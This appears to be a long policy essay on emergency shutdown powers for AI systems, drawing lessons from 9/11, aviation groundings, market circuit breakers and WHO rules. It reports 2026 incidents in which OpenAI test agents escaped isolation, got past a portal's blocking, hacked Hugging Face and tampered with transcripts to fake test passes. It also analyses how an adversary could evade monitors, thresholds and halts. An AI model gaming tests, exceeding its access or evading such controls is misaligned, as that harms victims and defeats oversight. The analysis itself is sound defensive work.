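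Other countries have comparable network powers. In Britain, a minister can require the communications regulator to suspend or restrict a network or service to protect public safety or national security. China's Cybersecurity Law allows temporary limits on communications in particular regions during major security incidents, with the approval of the State Council, the country's cabinet. Such orders could isolate a network quickly if its operators had prepared, but they apply only within the issuing country and affect everyone on the network.

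Two agreements from September 2026 provide for communication and promises, but neither gives anyone the power to halt an AI system. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press reported it as an agreement to self-police. The United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, with a further exchange due by November, according to Reuters. The channel could be very useful if harmful traffic came from a data centre in the other country, because only that country's authorities could order the operator to act, though they could refuse to do so.

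### Shutdown laws under discussion

American legislators have proposed filling the gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in a House committee in late November. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

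The bill covers a system only if it cost more than $100 million in computing to train and its operator earned at least $500 million from offering it to others in the previous year. A stolen copy in a criminal's hands would have no such operator, so the order would often bind nobody. The bill also excludes incidents in structured testing, although the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed that breach two days before the bill was introduced. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, whereas governments have 24 hours to notify the WHO of an outbreak after assessing it.

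California published a more detailed plan in November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. Courts could review the order afterwards, as they can with the FAA's groundings, but it would stay in force during the review unless a judge suspended it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would use the power when a company refused to contain its own system. The plan would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

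California has no such power yet, and the legislature would have to grant it. Al Bayan's *California Moves to Take the AI Off Switch from Companies*, a report in an Emirati newspaper, says that under the plan developers would prepare containment procedures with their cloud providers, and independent testers would regularly check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. According to the state's report, models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable, so the proposed power would work best before a model had spread.

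### Deciding that an emergency has begun

A shutdown power is of little use if nobody can say when to use it. Clear thresholds are lacking, and Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks do not yet share a consistent approach to escalating a risk. Detection is also weak, because developers do most of the testing and monitoring themselves, with limited outside checks, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Governments also lack a shared account of which warning signs matter. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

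Gomez, Harré and colleagues tried to write the missing criteria in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026). Their eight criteria include whether an AI caused the event, how severe the harm was, and whether containment needed international coordination. When they applied the criteria to ten incidents, five warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert, and three warranted no international response. They chose the incidents to cover different kinds of risk, so these proportions don't show how common emergencies are. The exercise was more useful for finding events that existing laws would miss.

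Suppose someone copies a dangerous model's weights to servers abroad but has not yet used them. Under California's AI safety law, SB 53, as Gomez and colleagues read it, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only after death, injury or property damage. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also mostly requires harm. The framework Gomez and colleagues propose would call for an immediate international response, on the model of the WHO's single-case rule for smallpox. That seems right for containment, since there may be only one copy to find at that stage.

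The laws also tend to judge each incident separately. An error that caused modest damage at a thousand companies might fall below the threshold at each one. EU rules for banks avoid this by requiring firms to count computer incidents with the same root cause as one. Those rules also use measures a firm can check, such as whether an incident affected more than 100,000 clients or lasted more than 24 hours. AI regulators could set similar figures, but Gomez and colleagues caution that a threshold has no effect if no company or agency collects the data needed to apply it.

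China has gone further than most countries in including AI in its general emergency system. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidance for generative AI, updated that September, defines four levels of severity and divides the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery, as China does for natural disasters. But most of China's AI rules concern content and ordinary security, and the researchers consider preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped. They recommend that developers commit in advance to safety measures for each level of dangerous capability. Such commitments might prevent an emergency, but they would not settle who stops a system that is already out of control.

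Reporting deadlines already differ between jurisdictions. According to Zhang and colleagues, California allows 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, allows 72 hours to report safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. One incident could therefore be subject to several deadlines, and officials in different places could learn of it days apart.

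Besides pre-defined triggers, Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving public AI safety and security institutes formal authority to respond in a crisis. Most of these institutes now advise or monitor. The proposal also calls for tested shutdown procedures and private channels between governments and experts. Companies hold much of the relevant information, so an institute with a legal mandate but no access to their data would still be slow to act.

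*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants acted as senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to assess what the attack meant for national security, discuss responses and recommend one to the President. Without an agreed trigger, real officials would have to go through the same steps, and they might not know at first whether an AI, a criminal group or a foreign government was behind the attack. They would need help from different people in each case, and if they mistook a rogue AI for a foreign attack, they could lose the cooperation of the government whose servers the AI was using.

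## What changes when the hazard adapts to the rules?

A fixed emergency rule works best against a hazard that cannot respond to it. An adversary who knows the rule can stay below its trigger, set off the trigger on purpose, falsify the measurement or wait for the halt to end. The US hijacking procedure failed on 11 September 2001 largely because it was designed for hijackers who behaved differently. Keeping thresholds secret, using independent measurements and requiring proof of safety before a halt ends make a rule harder to defeat, but they bring more false alarms, longer halts or slower decisions.

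### From ash to adversaries

A hazard is passive if the emergency rules don't affect how it behaves, and adaptive if it changes in response to them. The table runs from the most passive hazard to the most adaptive.

| Hazard | Response to emergency rules | Speed of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic ash | None | – |
| A virus | Variants that get past the measures spread further | Weeks to years |
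| Traders | They act ahead of an expected halt | Seconds to days |
| Hijackers | They plan around the expected procedure | Before the attack, and during it |
| A capable AI system | It might plan around the rules and revise the plan as they take effect | Possibly minutes, in many places |

The volcanic ash of 2010 would have drifted over Europe in the same way if every airport had stayed open. A virus evolves but can't anticipate the response. Traders can, which is the basis of the magnet effect, but most of them only want to avoid getting stuck in a halt, whereas hijackers want the response to fail.

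A rule's good record is strong evidence that it will work against a passive hazard, because the next case will probably resemble earlier ones. The record is much weaker evidence that the rule will work against an adversary, who can choose a case that the rule does not cover.

### Would most AI failures be accidents?

Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control over AI from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally works against human control. One of his accidental cases is a chain reaction among AI systems that respond to one another faster than people can follow, much like a flash crash. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for such cases because disconnecting the systems from one another stops the danger.

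The best evidence that many failures would be accidental comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes between attempts. Since total error equals bias squared plus variance, they could measure what share of the error was inconsistent:

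error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

If a model's total error is 0.20 and variance contributes 0.15, its error-incoherence is 75%. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would score close to zero.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their errors became. This held even among attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

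This is a good reason to build circuit breakers for accidents, but not to build only those. Error-incoherence measures the mix of failures, not the damage each kind does. If only one failure in a hundred were purposeful but it did a thousand times as much damage as each other failure, purposeful failures would account for about 91% of the damage. The tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives were not meaningfully wrong for those tasks. They worry that consistent errors would come to dominate if developers trained a model towards the wrong objective.

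The models tested date from 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and none of the tests measured how a model responds to someone trying to stop it. Even with an erratic model, responders face an adaptive adversary if a criminal directs it, changes its instructions after each failure and tries again.

Responders may not know at first whether an incident is an accident or an attack. Gruetzemacher describes AI systems whose combined behaviour looks adversarial although none of them has a strategy. Responders who mistake an accident for an attack will probably keep the halt in place too long, while those who make the opposite mistake may lift it while the adversary is still active.

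### A procedure for a different hijacking

In 2001 the FAA's hijacking procedure began with the pilot, who was supposed to report the hijacking by radio or enter the code 7500 on the transponder, which sends an aircraft's identity and altitude to controllers. The controller would tell a supervisor, who would pass the report up the chain to a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters. To get a fighter escort, the coordinator had to ask the Pentagon's command centre, which needed approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense. The order then went down NORAD's chain of command. The fighters were to follow five miles behind the airliner and monitor it.

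The staff of the 9/11 Commission found that this procedure depended on three presumptions: that the aircraft would be easy to identify and would not try to disappear, that there would be time to go through both chains of command, and that the hijacking would take the traditional form. They judged it "unsuited in every respect" for what happened.

The hijackers turned off the transponders on three of the four aircraft. On the fourth, United Airlines Flight 175, the transponder code changed twice, but nobody noticed for several minutes because its controller was looking for the first hijacked aircraft, American Airlines Flight 11. Controllers could still search for a plain radar echo, which doesn't identify the aircraft or show its altitude. When American 77 vanished from the screens at 8:56, controllers in Indianapolis thought it had crashed. They searched to the west and southwest, along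 its planned route, while it flew east towards Washington undetected for 36 minutes.

The chain of command was also too slow. Boston Center skipped most of it and reached the military's air defence sector directly at 8:37. The regional commander, Major General Larry Arnold, told the sector to launch its fighters and said they would get permission later. Even with these shortcuts, the fighters did not take off until 8:53, about six minutes after American 11 hit the North Tower.

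The Rutgers Law Review account shows that officials followed the chain more closely for United 93. At 9:36 Cleveland Center asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to contact a nearby base itself. The Command Center replied that people higher up had to decide. It raised the question with headquarters at 9:49. The aircraft crashed at 10:03, and the military first heard about the flight at 10:07.

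Under the third presumption, crews were supposed to cooperate until the aircraft landed and negotiations could begin. The hijackers of American 11 and United 93 announced that they were returning to the airport, and one on United 93 mentioned demands. A traditional hijacker might have said the same things, and they may have discouraged resistance. It is unclear how much the hijackers knew about the FAA's internal procedure, but they didn't need the details to guess that passengers would be told to stay calm.

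The passengers and crew of United 93 abandoned the procedure during the flight. The plane had taken off more than 40 minutes late, so both crashes in New York had already happened when the hijackers took over at 9:28. About half an hour later, the passengers attacked the cockpit.

On September 11, even when screening picked out the right people, the response suited a different threat. Jamie Gorelick, a member of the 9/11 Commission, said that airport screening had flagged about half of the hijackers, but the only extra measures concerned their checked bags. Monte Belger of the FAA testified that landing the aircraft and negotiating had worked throughout the years before the attacks. He knew of no exercise that had tested this approach against intelligence about what terrorists might be planning, and said that the FAA was not receiving such intelligence.

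### An order that did not require identification

Ben Sliney's order to land every aircraft did not depend on any of the three presumptions. Controllers could carry it out without knowing which aircraft were hostile or what the hijackers wanted, and Sliney did not wait for approval from the Pentagon. The order could not force United 93 to land, but it reduced the number of aircraft that other hijackers could have seized. It was also very disruptive, since thousands of aircraft had to land when only one hijacked airliner was still flying.

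Trying to single out hostile aircraft led to serious mistakes that morning. At 9:21 the FAA told the military that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington, although it had crashed 34 minutes earlier. Fighters took off from Langley, Virginia, to meet it, but confusion over their flight plan sent them out over the ocean, and they were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon. Boston Center also suspected Delta 1989, mainly because it was the same type of aircraft as the first two hijacked planes and, like them, had left Boston on a transcontinental flight. The military launched fighters from Ohio and Michigan to intercept it, but nobody had hijacked it.

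Warning pilots was a simpler measure that would not have required identification either. Boston Center warned pilots in its own area to tighten cockpit security and asked the Command Center to warn aircraft nationwide. According to Gorelick, the request came at 9:16, twelve minutes before the attack on United 93's cockpit. The Commission's staff found no evidence that the Command Center's managers told any centre to issue the warning.

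The AI equivalent of the landing order would be for a developer to stop every copy of a model on its servers before working out which one is doing harm.

### Four ways to defeat a fixed rule

An adversary may stay just below the trigger. If the trigger is a certain amount of damage within a day, the adversary can do slightly less and continue the next day. The rule then limits daily damage but not the total.

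An adversary can also trigger the rule with false alarms, which cause needless halts and make people trust the alarm less. In the first section's comparison of expected losses, one alarm in five was real, and acting at once saved $4.8 billion while wasting $3.6 billion. If an adversary doubles the number of alarms by adding fakes, only one in ten is real. The saving falls to $2.4 billion and the waste rises to about $4.1 billion, so consulting first becomes the better policy. An adversary could therefore get a useful emergency power withdrawn by triggering it repeatedly.

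The hazard may also corrupt the measurement, as the hijackers did with the transponders. This can suppress a real alarm or create a false one. US exchanges reduce this danger by basing their trigger on a broad index.

Finally, the hazard may wait out the halt. A 15-minute pause gives buyers time to return to a stock market, but it delays a patient adversary by only 15 minutes. Gruetzemacher adds that a rogue AI restarting from dormant copies might be better prepared the second time, because it would have learned from the failed attempt.

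### A secret threshold

Suppose a rule halts an AI system's network access when incidents linked to the system affect 100 networks. If the threshold is public and the measurement is accurate, an actor that always stops at 90 will never trigger the rule.

Defenders could instead draw a secret threshold at random, with every value between 50 and 150 equally likely. The actor then has a 40% chance of crossing it at 90, because it does so whenever the draw falls between 50 and 90. If the actor makes three such attempts and defenders draw a new threshold each time, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Defenders have to redraw because, if they kept the first threshold, an actor that got away with 90 once could safely do it again.

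The secret random threshold also halts some innocent activity. A faulty software update that affected 60 networks would never trigger the public threshold but would trigger the secret one 10% of the time. Such events may be far more common than attacks. If there were 50 innocent events that peaked at 60 networks for every attack that peaked at 90, defenders would expect five false halts and only 0.4 correct ones, or about twelve false halts for each correct one.

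Randomness also makes the rule less reliable against passive hazards. An accidental failure that spreads to 120 networks always triggers the public rule but triggers the random one only 70% of the time. Defenders could fix this by drawing the secret threshold from between 50 and 100, so that a spread to 100 networks always triggers a halt. The actor at 90 would then trigger a halt 80% of the time, but the harmless update would also trigger one 20% of the time.

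| Event | Public threshold of 100 | Secret, 50 to 150 | Secret, 50 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile actor stops at 90 | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Innocent peak of 60 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Accident reaches 120 | 100% | 70% | 100% |

The actor can adapt to the random rule too, and its best choice depends on how much it would lose if detected. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models an attacker that keeps its gains even if defenders detect it, but loses a fixed amount when they do. Suppose the actor gains 1 for each network it affects and loses 100 if detected. Under the public threshold, it gains 90 by stopping at 90 networks. If the threshold is secret and equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 150, stopping at 90 carries a 40% chance of detection, so the expected gain drops to 90 − 0.4 × 100, or 50. The actor would expect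 the same gain from stopping anywhere else in that range.

If an actor would lose 200 by being detected, it does best to stop at 50. If it would lose only 40, its expected payoff is 74 from stopping at 90 and 110 from continuing to 150, so it does as much damage as it can. A secret threshold therefore deters an actor only if it would lose a lot by being detected. A rogue AI with copies elsewhere would lose little, although a halt could still limit the damage.

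Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender in their model must randomise, and that it can do so using only thresholds on the attacker's gain. The probability of each threshold should be mainly proportional to how much more the attacker would gain by going slightly further. In the example, every extra network is worth the same, so each threshold should be equally likely. If the hundredth network gave access to a payment system, defenders should make a threshold near 100 more likely. The attacker's best response is to imitate only the kinds of normal activity that bring it the most gain, and these are also the cases in which defenders will find it hardest to avoid false alarms.

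### Inspectors who cannot be everywhere

Research on this kind of problem began in the 1960s with arms control. An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and another party with a reason to break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications including auditing and environmental monitoring, and treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which the inspected party can influence the data.

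*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the simplest game, in which inspection takes resources and no fixed choice is stable for either side. If the inspector always comes, nobody breaks the rules and the visits seem wasteful, but if he never comes, people gain by breaking them. Each side therefore has to act at random, with carefully chosen probabilities.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends this to an inspector who must spread a few visits over a longer period. Take a simple case with two days, one inspection and one possible violation. The inspector gains 1 for catching the violation and loses 1 for missing it. If he always came on the first day, the other party would wait for the second, and if he always came on the second, it would act on the first.

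The inspector's best plan is to visit on the first day with probability one-third, and otherwise on the second. If the other party breaks the rules on the first day, he catches it a third of the time, gaining 1, and misses it two-thirds of the time, losing 1, for an average loss of one-third. If it waits, it can see whether he has already used his visit. A third of the time he has, so it breaks the rules on the second day and he loses 1. Otherwise it obeys the rules because it knows he is coming, and he loses nothing. His average loss is again one-third, so the other party gains nothing by waiting.

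The inspector does better if he can publicly commit to a random schedule and the other party also loses something when caught. In that version, von Stengel finds that the other party obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. A government that could tolerate only one national network shutdown a year would be in a similar position. The threat of a shutdown might deter an adversary until the government carried it out, but would be a much weaker deterrent afterwards.

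Since 2007, a system called ARMOR has randomised vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), ARMOR's designers assumed that an attacker would watch the patrols, work out how often they covered each place and choose the best target. The patrols can still work because the attacker knows only the odds, not where the officers will be that day. The US air marshals, who guard some airline flights, began using a similar system in 2009.

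ARMOR's effectiveness is hard to measure because attacks on airports are rare. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), airport police seized significantly more guns and drugs after its introduction and kept using it for ten years. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, since smugglers are not terrorists and other things may have changed at the same time. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports that researchers have also tested such systems with both novices and security experts playing the adversary.

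A random patrol is also much less disruptive than a random shutdown. A police dog check delays a passenger by a few seconds, while a hospital that loses its network may have to turn patients away. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* notes that both the inspector and the inspected party want to avoid false alarms, and that the inspected party obeys the rules in the vast majority of cases. Random triggers are therefore best for mild measures, such as a closer check or a brief limit on one agent's access.

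### What each defence costs

| Defence | Tactic it counters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random, secret threshold | Staying below the trigger | More false halts and, with some ranges, missed accidents |
| Discretion to act below the trigger | Staying below the trigger | Slower decisions, mistakes and misuse |
| Several independent measurements | False triggers and corrupted data | Equipment, staff and disputes between sources |
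| Treating lost data as an alarm | Corrupted data | Halts caused by ordinary faults or sabotage |
| Reopening only on evidence | Outwaiting the halt | Longer halts |
| Halting everything without identifying the source | Disguise | Innocent activity stops too |

Some of these defences weaken others. After the 2001 attacks, the FAA told controllers to report even slight deviations, radio failures and transponder problems to NORAD at once. This makes it harder for a hijacked aircraft to disappear, but it also causes false alarms, such as the photographic flight that passed Manhattan in 2004. Gruetzemacher wants systems to disconnect by default if an adversary compromises their circuit breaker, but an adversary that wanted a shutdown could then cause one by attacking the breaker.

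The rule for combining monitors affects both how often false halts occur and how easily an adversary can cause or prevent a halt. Suppose three independent monitors each have a 5% chance of a false alarm on a given day. If any one of them can order a halt, false halts occur on about 14% of days, and an adversary can cause one by corrupting a single monitor. If all three must agree, false halts almost disappear, but an adversary can prevent a real halt by corrupting one monitor. If two must agree, false halts occur on about 0.7% of days, and an adversary has to corrupt two monitors either to cause a halt or to prevent one. These results depend on the monitors being independent, because three monitors that rely on the same log can all fail together.

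Secrecy also makes a rule harder to supervise. An official could halt a company's system for political reasons and claim that it had crossed a secret threshold. Officials could deposit each threshold with a court or auditor beforehand, and publish it once it was no longer in use. This would let others check the decision afterwards, but more people would know the threshold and could leak it.

Requiring evidence before lifting a halt is probably the most important defence against an adversary. But an adversary may go quiet during the halt, so a lack of activity proves little. Gruetzemacher expects containment measures against an adversary to need approval at the level of national security. Automatic circuit breakers for accidents are politically easier, so governments may well build those first and have nothing suitable for an adversary.

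## What would the three models have done in the AI incidents of 2026?

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website and then into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. A public circuit breaker, a government official with power to order a halt, and a duty to report within 24 hours would probably have done little to stop either intrusion, because nobody outside OpenAI knew enough in time. The best chance to intervene came two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. This comparison is inferred from the published timelines, since nobody has tested the three models on these incidents.

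### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off and no direct internet access, and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass.

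| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and takes the service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
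| 11 July | Agents first extract confidential data from Hugging Face's working systems |
| 13 July | The attack ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert at 12:03; OpenAI starts stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were the likely attackers and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

METR did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the only source for the dates of the alerts is the company's own account. That account is at least unflattering to OpenAI, which admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

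It is less clear what ended the attack. METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons it does not know, and that activity then wound down. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last recorded action at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian intrusion came first but took much longer to emerge. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November.

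OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September (Australian time), about 83 days after the access on 18 June (US time). The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office did not hear for nine days.

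The damage was small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

### Which public number could have triggered a halt?

The US market-wide circuit breaker relies on an index that anyone can watch. Neither intrusion had an obvious equivalent. The public first learned of the Hugging Face attack from the company's disclosure, three days after it ended, and of the Medicare intrusion from the Prime Minister's announcement on 24 September, 97 days after the access.

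A rule triggered by the number of affected organisations would have done no better. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A threshold of 100 might therefore have been reached eventually, but only after OpenAI had spent weeks searching its old records, and the rule would then have halted the wrong tests.

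OpenAI had a much better measurement available internally. These agents were not supposed to reach the internet, so a single outside connection could have been the trigger, much as a single case of smallpox is under the IHR. After the hacking tests resumed, agents first reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, more than three days before the first breach of Hugging Face's systems. However, OpenAI allowed limited internet access in some other experiments, so an automatic rule would have had to tell permitted connections from forbidden ones. A government could not have run this rule without access to the company's network records.

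The portal could have had its own circuit breaker, like the trading pause for a single stock. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the system had been blocking the agent and that it had found a way around. A website that shut out any visitor after several refusals might have ended the attempt, even if nobody knew the visitor was an AI. It would also have shut out some legitimate researchers, and the agent might have come back from another address. But the rule would have been easy to operate, and a false alarm would have done little harm.

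### Who knew enough to order a stop?

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a route through the network. The test was running on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could have stopped it. The on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary, and nothing in the company's report suggests that anyone wanted to stop the test but lacked the authority. Similarly, in 2001 Ben Sliney had the power to ground aircraft before he understood why he should.

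A halt on 27 June might not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face two weeks later. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, blocked the flaw that the agents had used, rebuilt the service and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents found another way out within about a day. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet grasped the significance of the message board. They had evidence that one flaw was closed, but not that the agents would stay isolated. An earlier halt would have helped only if the company had used the time to find out whether they would.

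Government officials had far less to go on. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that the company had told law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. An official copying Sliney's landing order would have had to make every major developer stop its agents. That would have been hard to justify for an intrusion that Hugging Face had already contained. It might also have hurt defenders, since Hugging Face used AI to detect and analyse the attack. The company used a model on its own servers because commercial models refused to process the attack data, but other victims might have depended on the models that the order switched off.

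Hugging Face's own security team came closest to acting as Sliney did, cutting network access without first working out who was attacking. Even so, about 58 hours passed between the first confirmed breach and the last recorded action. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. A faster response by Hugging Face could have saved most of that time.

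Pre-delegated authority would have helped most clearly on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. More than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test, and in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. If OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm had applied to this alert, the pause would have begun by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets.

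Even then, OpenAI could not have stopped everything at once. A developer is a good control point only if it knows where all the copies of its models are. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, but it found another version running and shut that down on 29 July.

An Australian official could have closed the Medicare portal without emergency powers, but no Australian authority knew of a reason to. OpenAI's email arrived long after the agent had finished.

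### What a 24-hour deadline would have changed

OpenAI found its likely connection to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. A 24-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. The company told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, so it would have met the deadline anyway.

The IHR model looks better if its deadlines run from the alert of 27 June. If OpenAI had been required to assess that alert within 48 hours and report it within another 24, the report would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the first breach. The event should have been reportable under a version of the IHR's four questions adapted to AI, because it was unusual and could have spread to other organisations. An OpenAI team had already seen forbidden internet access in May. But staff who thought the test could continue might well have answered no to both of those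 questions.

Victims could also have a duty to report. Hugging Face had detected the attack by 13 July, so a 24-hour limit would have moved its disclosure from 16 July to 14 July. An earlier public warning with the same contents would probably not have helped much, because when OpenAI learned of the attack on 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data.

The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing stolen credentials. Hugging Face then reported that the name of an OpenAI server had also appeared in its investigation. If Hugging Face had that detail earlier and could have shared it with developers in confidence, OpenAI might have recognised its own agents before the attack on its systems on 19 July. A central body like the WHO could help by circulating technical evidence that a victim would not want to publish.

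A deadline for notice would have changed the Medicare case most. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August at the latest, so notice would have been due by 13 August, 28 days before the email. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Earlier notice would have let Services Australia close the flaw sooner, though it could not have undone the access. An office that was always reachable, like the IHR's Focal Points, would also have avoided the 36 hours the email spent in an inbox, and perhaps most of the nine days before the Prime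 Minister's office heard.

Early reports contain more mistakes, and an agency that took a day and a half to see one email might cope badly with dozens of partial ones. A reporting duty is also hard to enforce when only the developer knows what happened. Kwon agreed that the Medicare intrusion might never have come to light without the company's email. The Australian government is now examining whether the intrusion broke the law, so the next developer may have less reason to come forward. Travel bans discourage governments from reporting outbreaks in the same way, though developers who stay silent are probably less likely to be found out.

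OpenAI supports mandatory reporting, and Australia is considering it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company as conceding that the industry does "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. Better monitoring has already shortened the delay. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's testimony that, shortly before the October hearing, the company alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. He credited alarms that now sound when a model uses the internet in a forbidden way during tests.

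### Where the time went

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the intrusion | About 2 days, by the victim | Up to 54 days, by OpenAI |
| Finding out whose agent did it | About 7 more days | No separate delay, since OpenAI was reviewing its own agents |
| Telling the victim | Same day | 29 days |
| Getting authority to act | No delay reported | No delay reported |

After the intrusions began, the slowest step was attribution at Hugging Face and detection in Australia. Neither delay came from waiting for permission. Both intrusions were over by the time anyone outside OpenAI could have consulted about these agents. By then, the hourly loss *g* in the first section's comparison was close to zero, so cutting the consultation time *T* would have saved almost nothing.

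Pre-delegation alone would therefore have gained about five hours on 19 July and nothing in the Medicare case. At Hugging Face, it could have gained two weeks if combined with a rule requiring a halt after the alert of 27 June and a demanding condition for restarting the tests. Most of that gain would have come from these two additions, because OpenAI already had the authority to halt the tests.

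Two incidents are little evidence for choosing a model, particularly when both involved one developer's agents during testing. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases in Australia, but the company did that search itself. The intrusions that developers and victims find may also be easier to detect than the ones they miss.

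Neither case involved an AI trying to resist a determined international response. The agents at OpenAI did tamper with some of their own transcripts, but METR found this only on a small scale, and the agents were trying to deceive the test's scorer. They were still running on computers that OpenAI controlled. If they had copied themselves to servers in several countries, OpenAI alone could not have stopped them, and getting each government to act might have become the longest step in the response.

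## Which design features would transfer to AI containment, and which would not?

The features most likely to transfer are arrangements among people. Operators who already make small stops can hold the power to make large ones, and governments can rank exemptions, test procedures and set expiry dates before anything goes wrong. The features least likely to transfer depend on how aircraft and exchanges work. In those systems, orders from one place reach nearly all the activity, a halt makes the hazard harmless, and communication lines stay open. Published triggers, duties to notify and expert committees could transfer with changes.

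The table shows which of fourteen features would transfer to containing a harmful AI agent with copies in several countries. A model that ran only on its developer's servers would meet more of the conditions.

| Feature | What made it work | Would AI containment meet that condition? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority held by operators who make smaller stops every day | Practice, live information and direct access to the controls | Yes, at developers and cloud companies, for their own systems | Transfers |
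| Graded levels | Holders could restrict part of the activity | Yes, from one account up to a whole network | Transfers |
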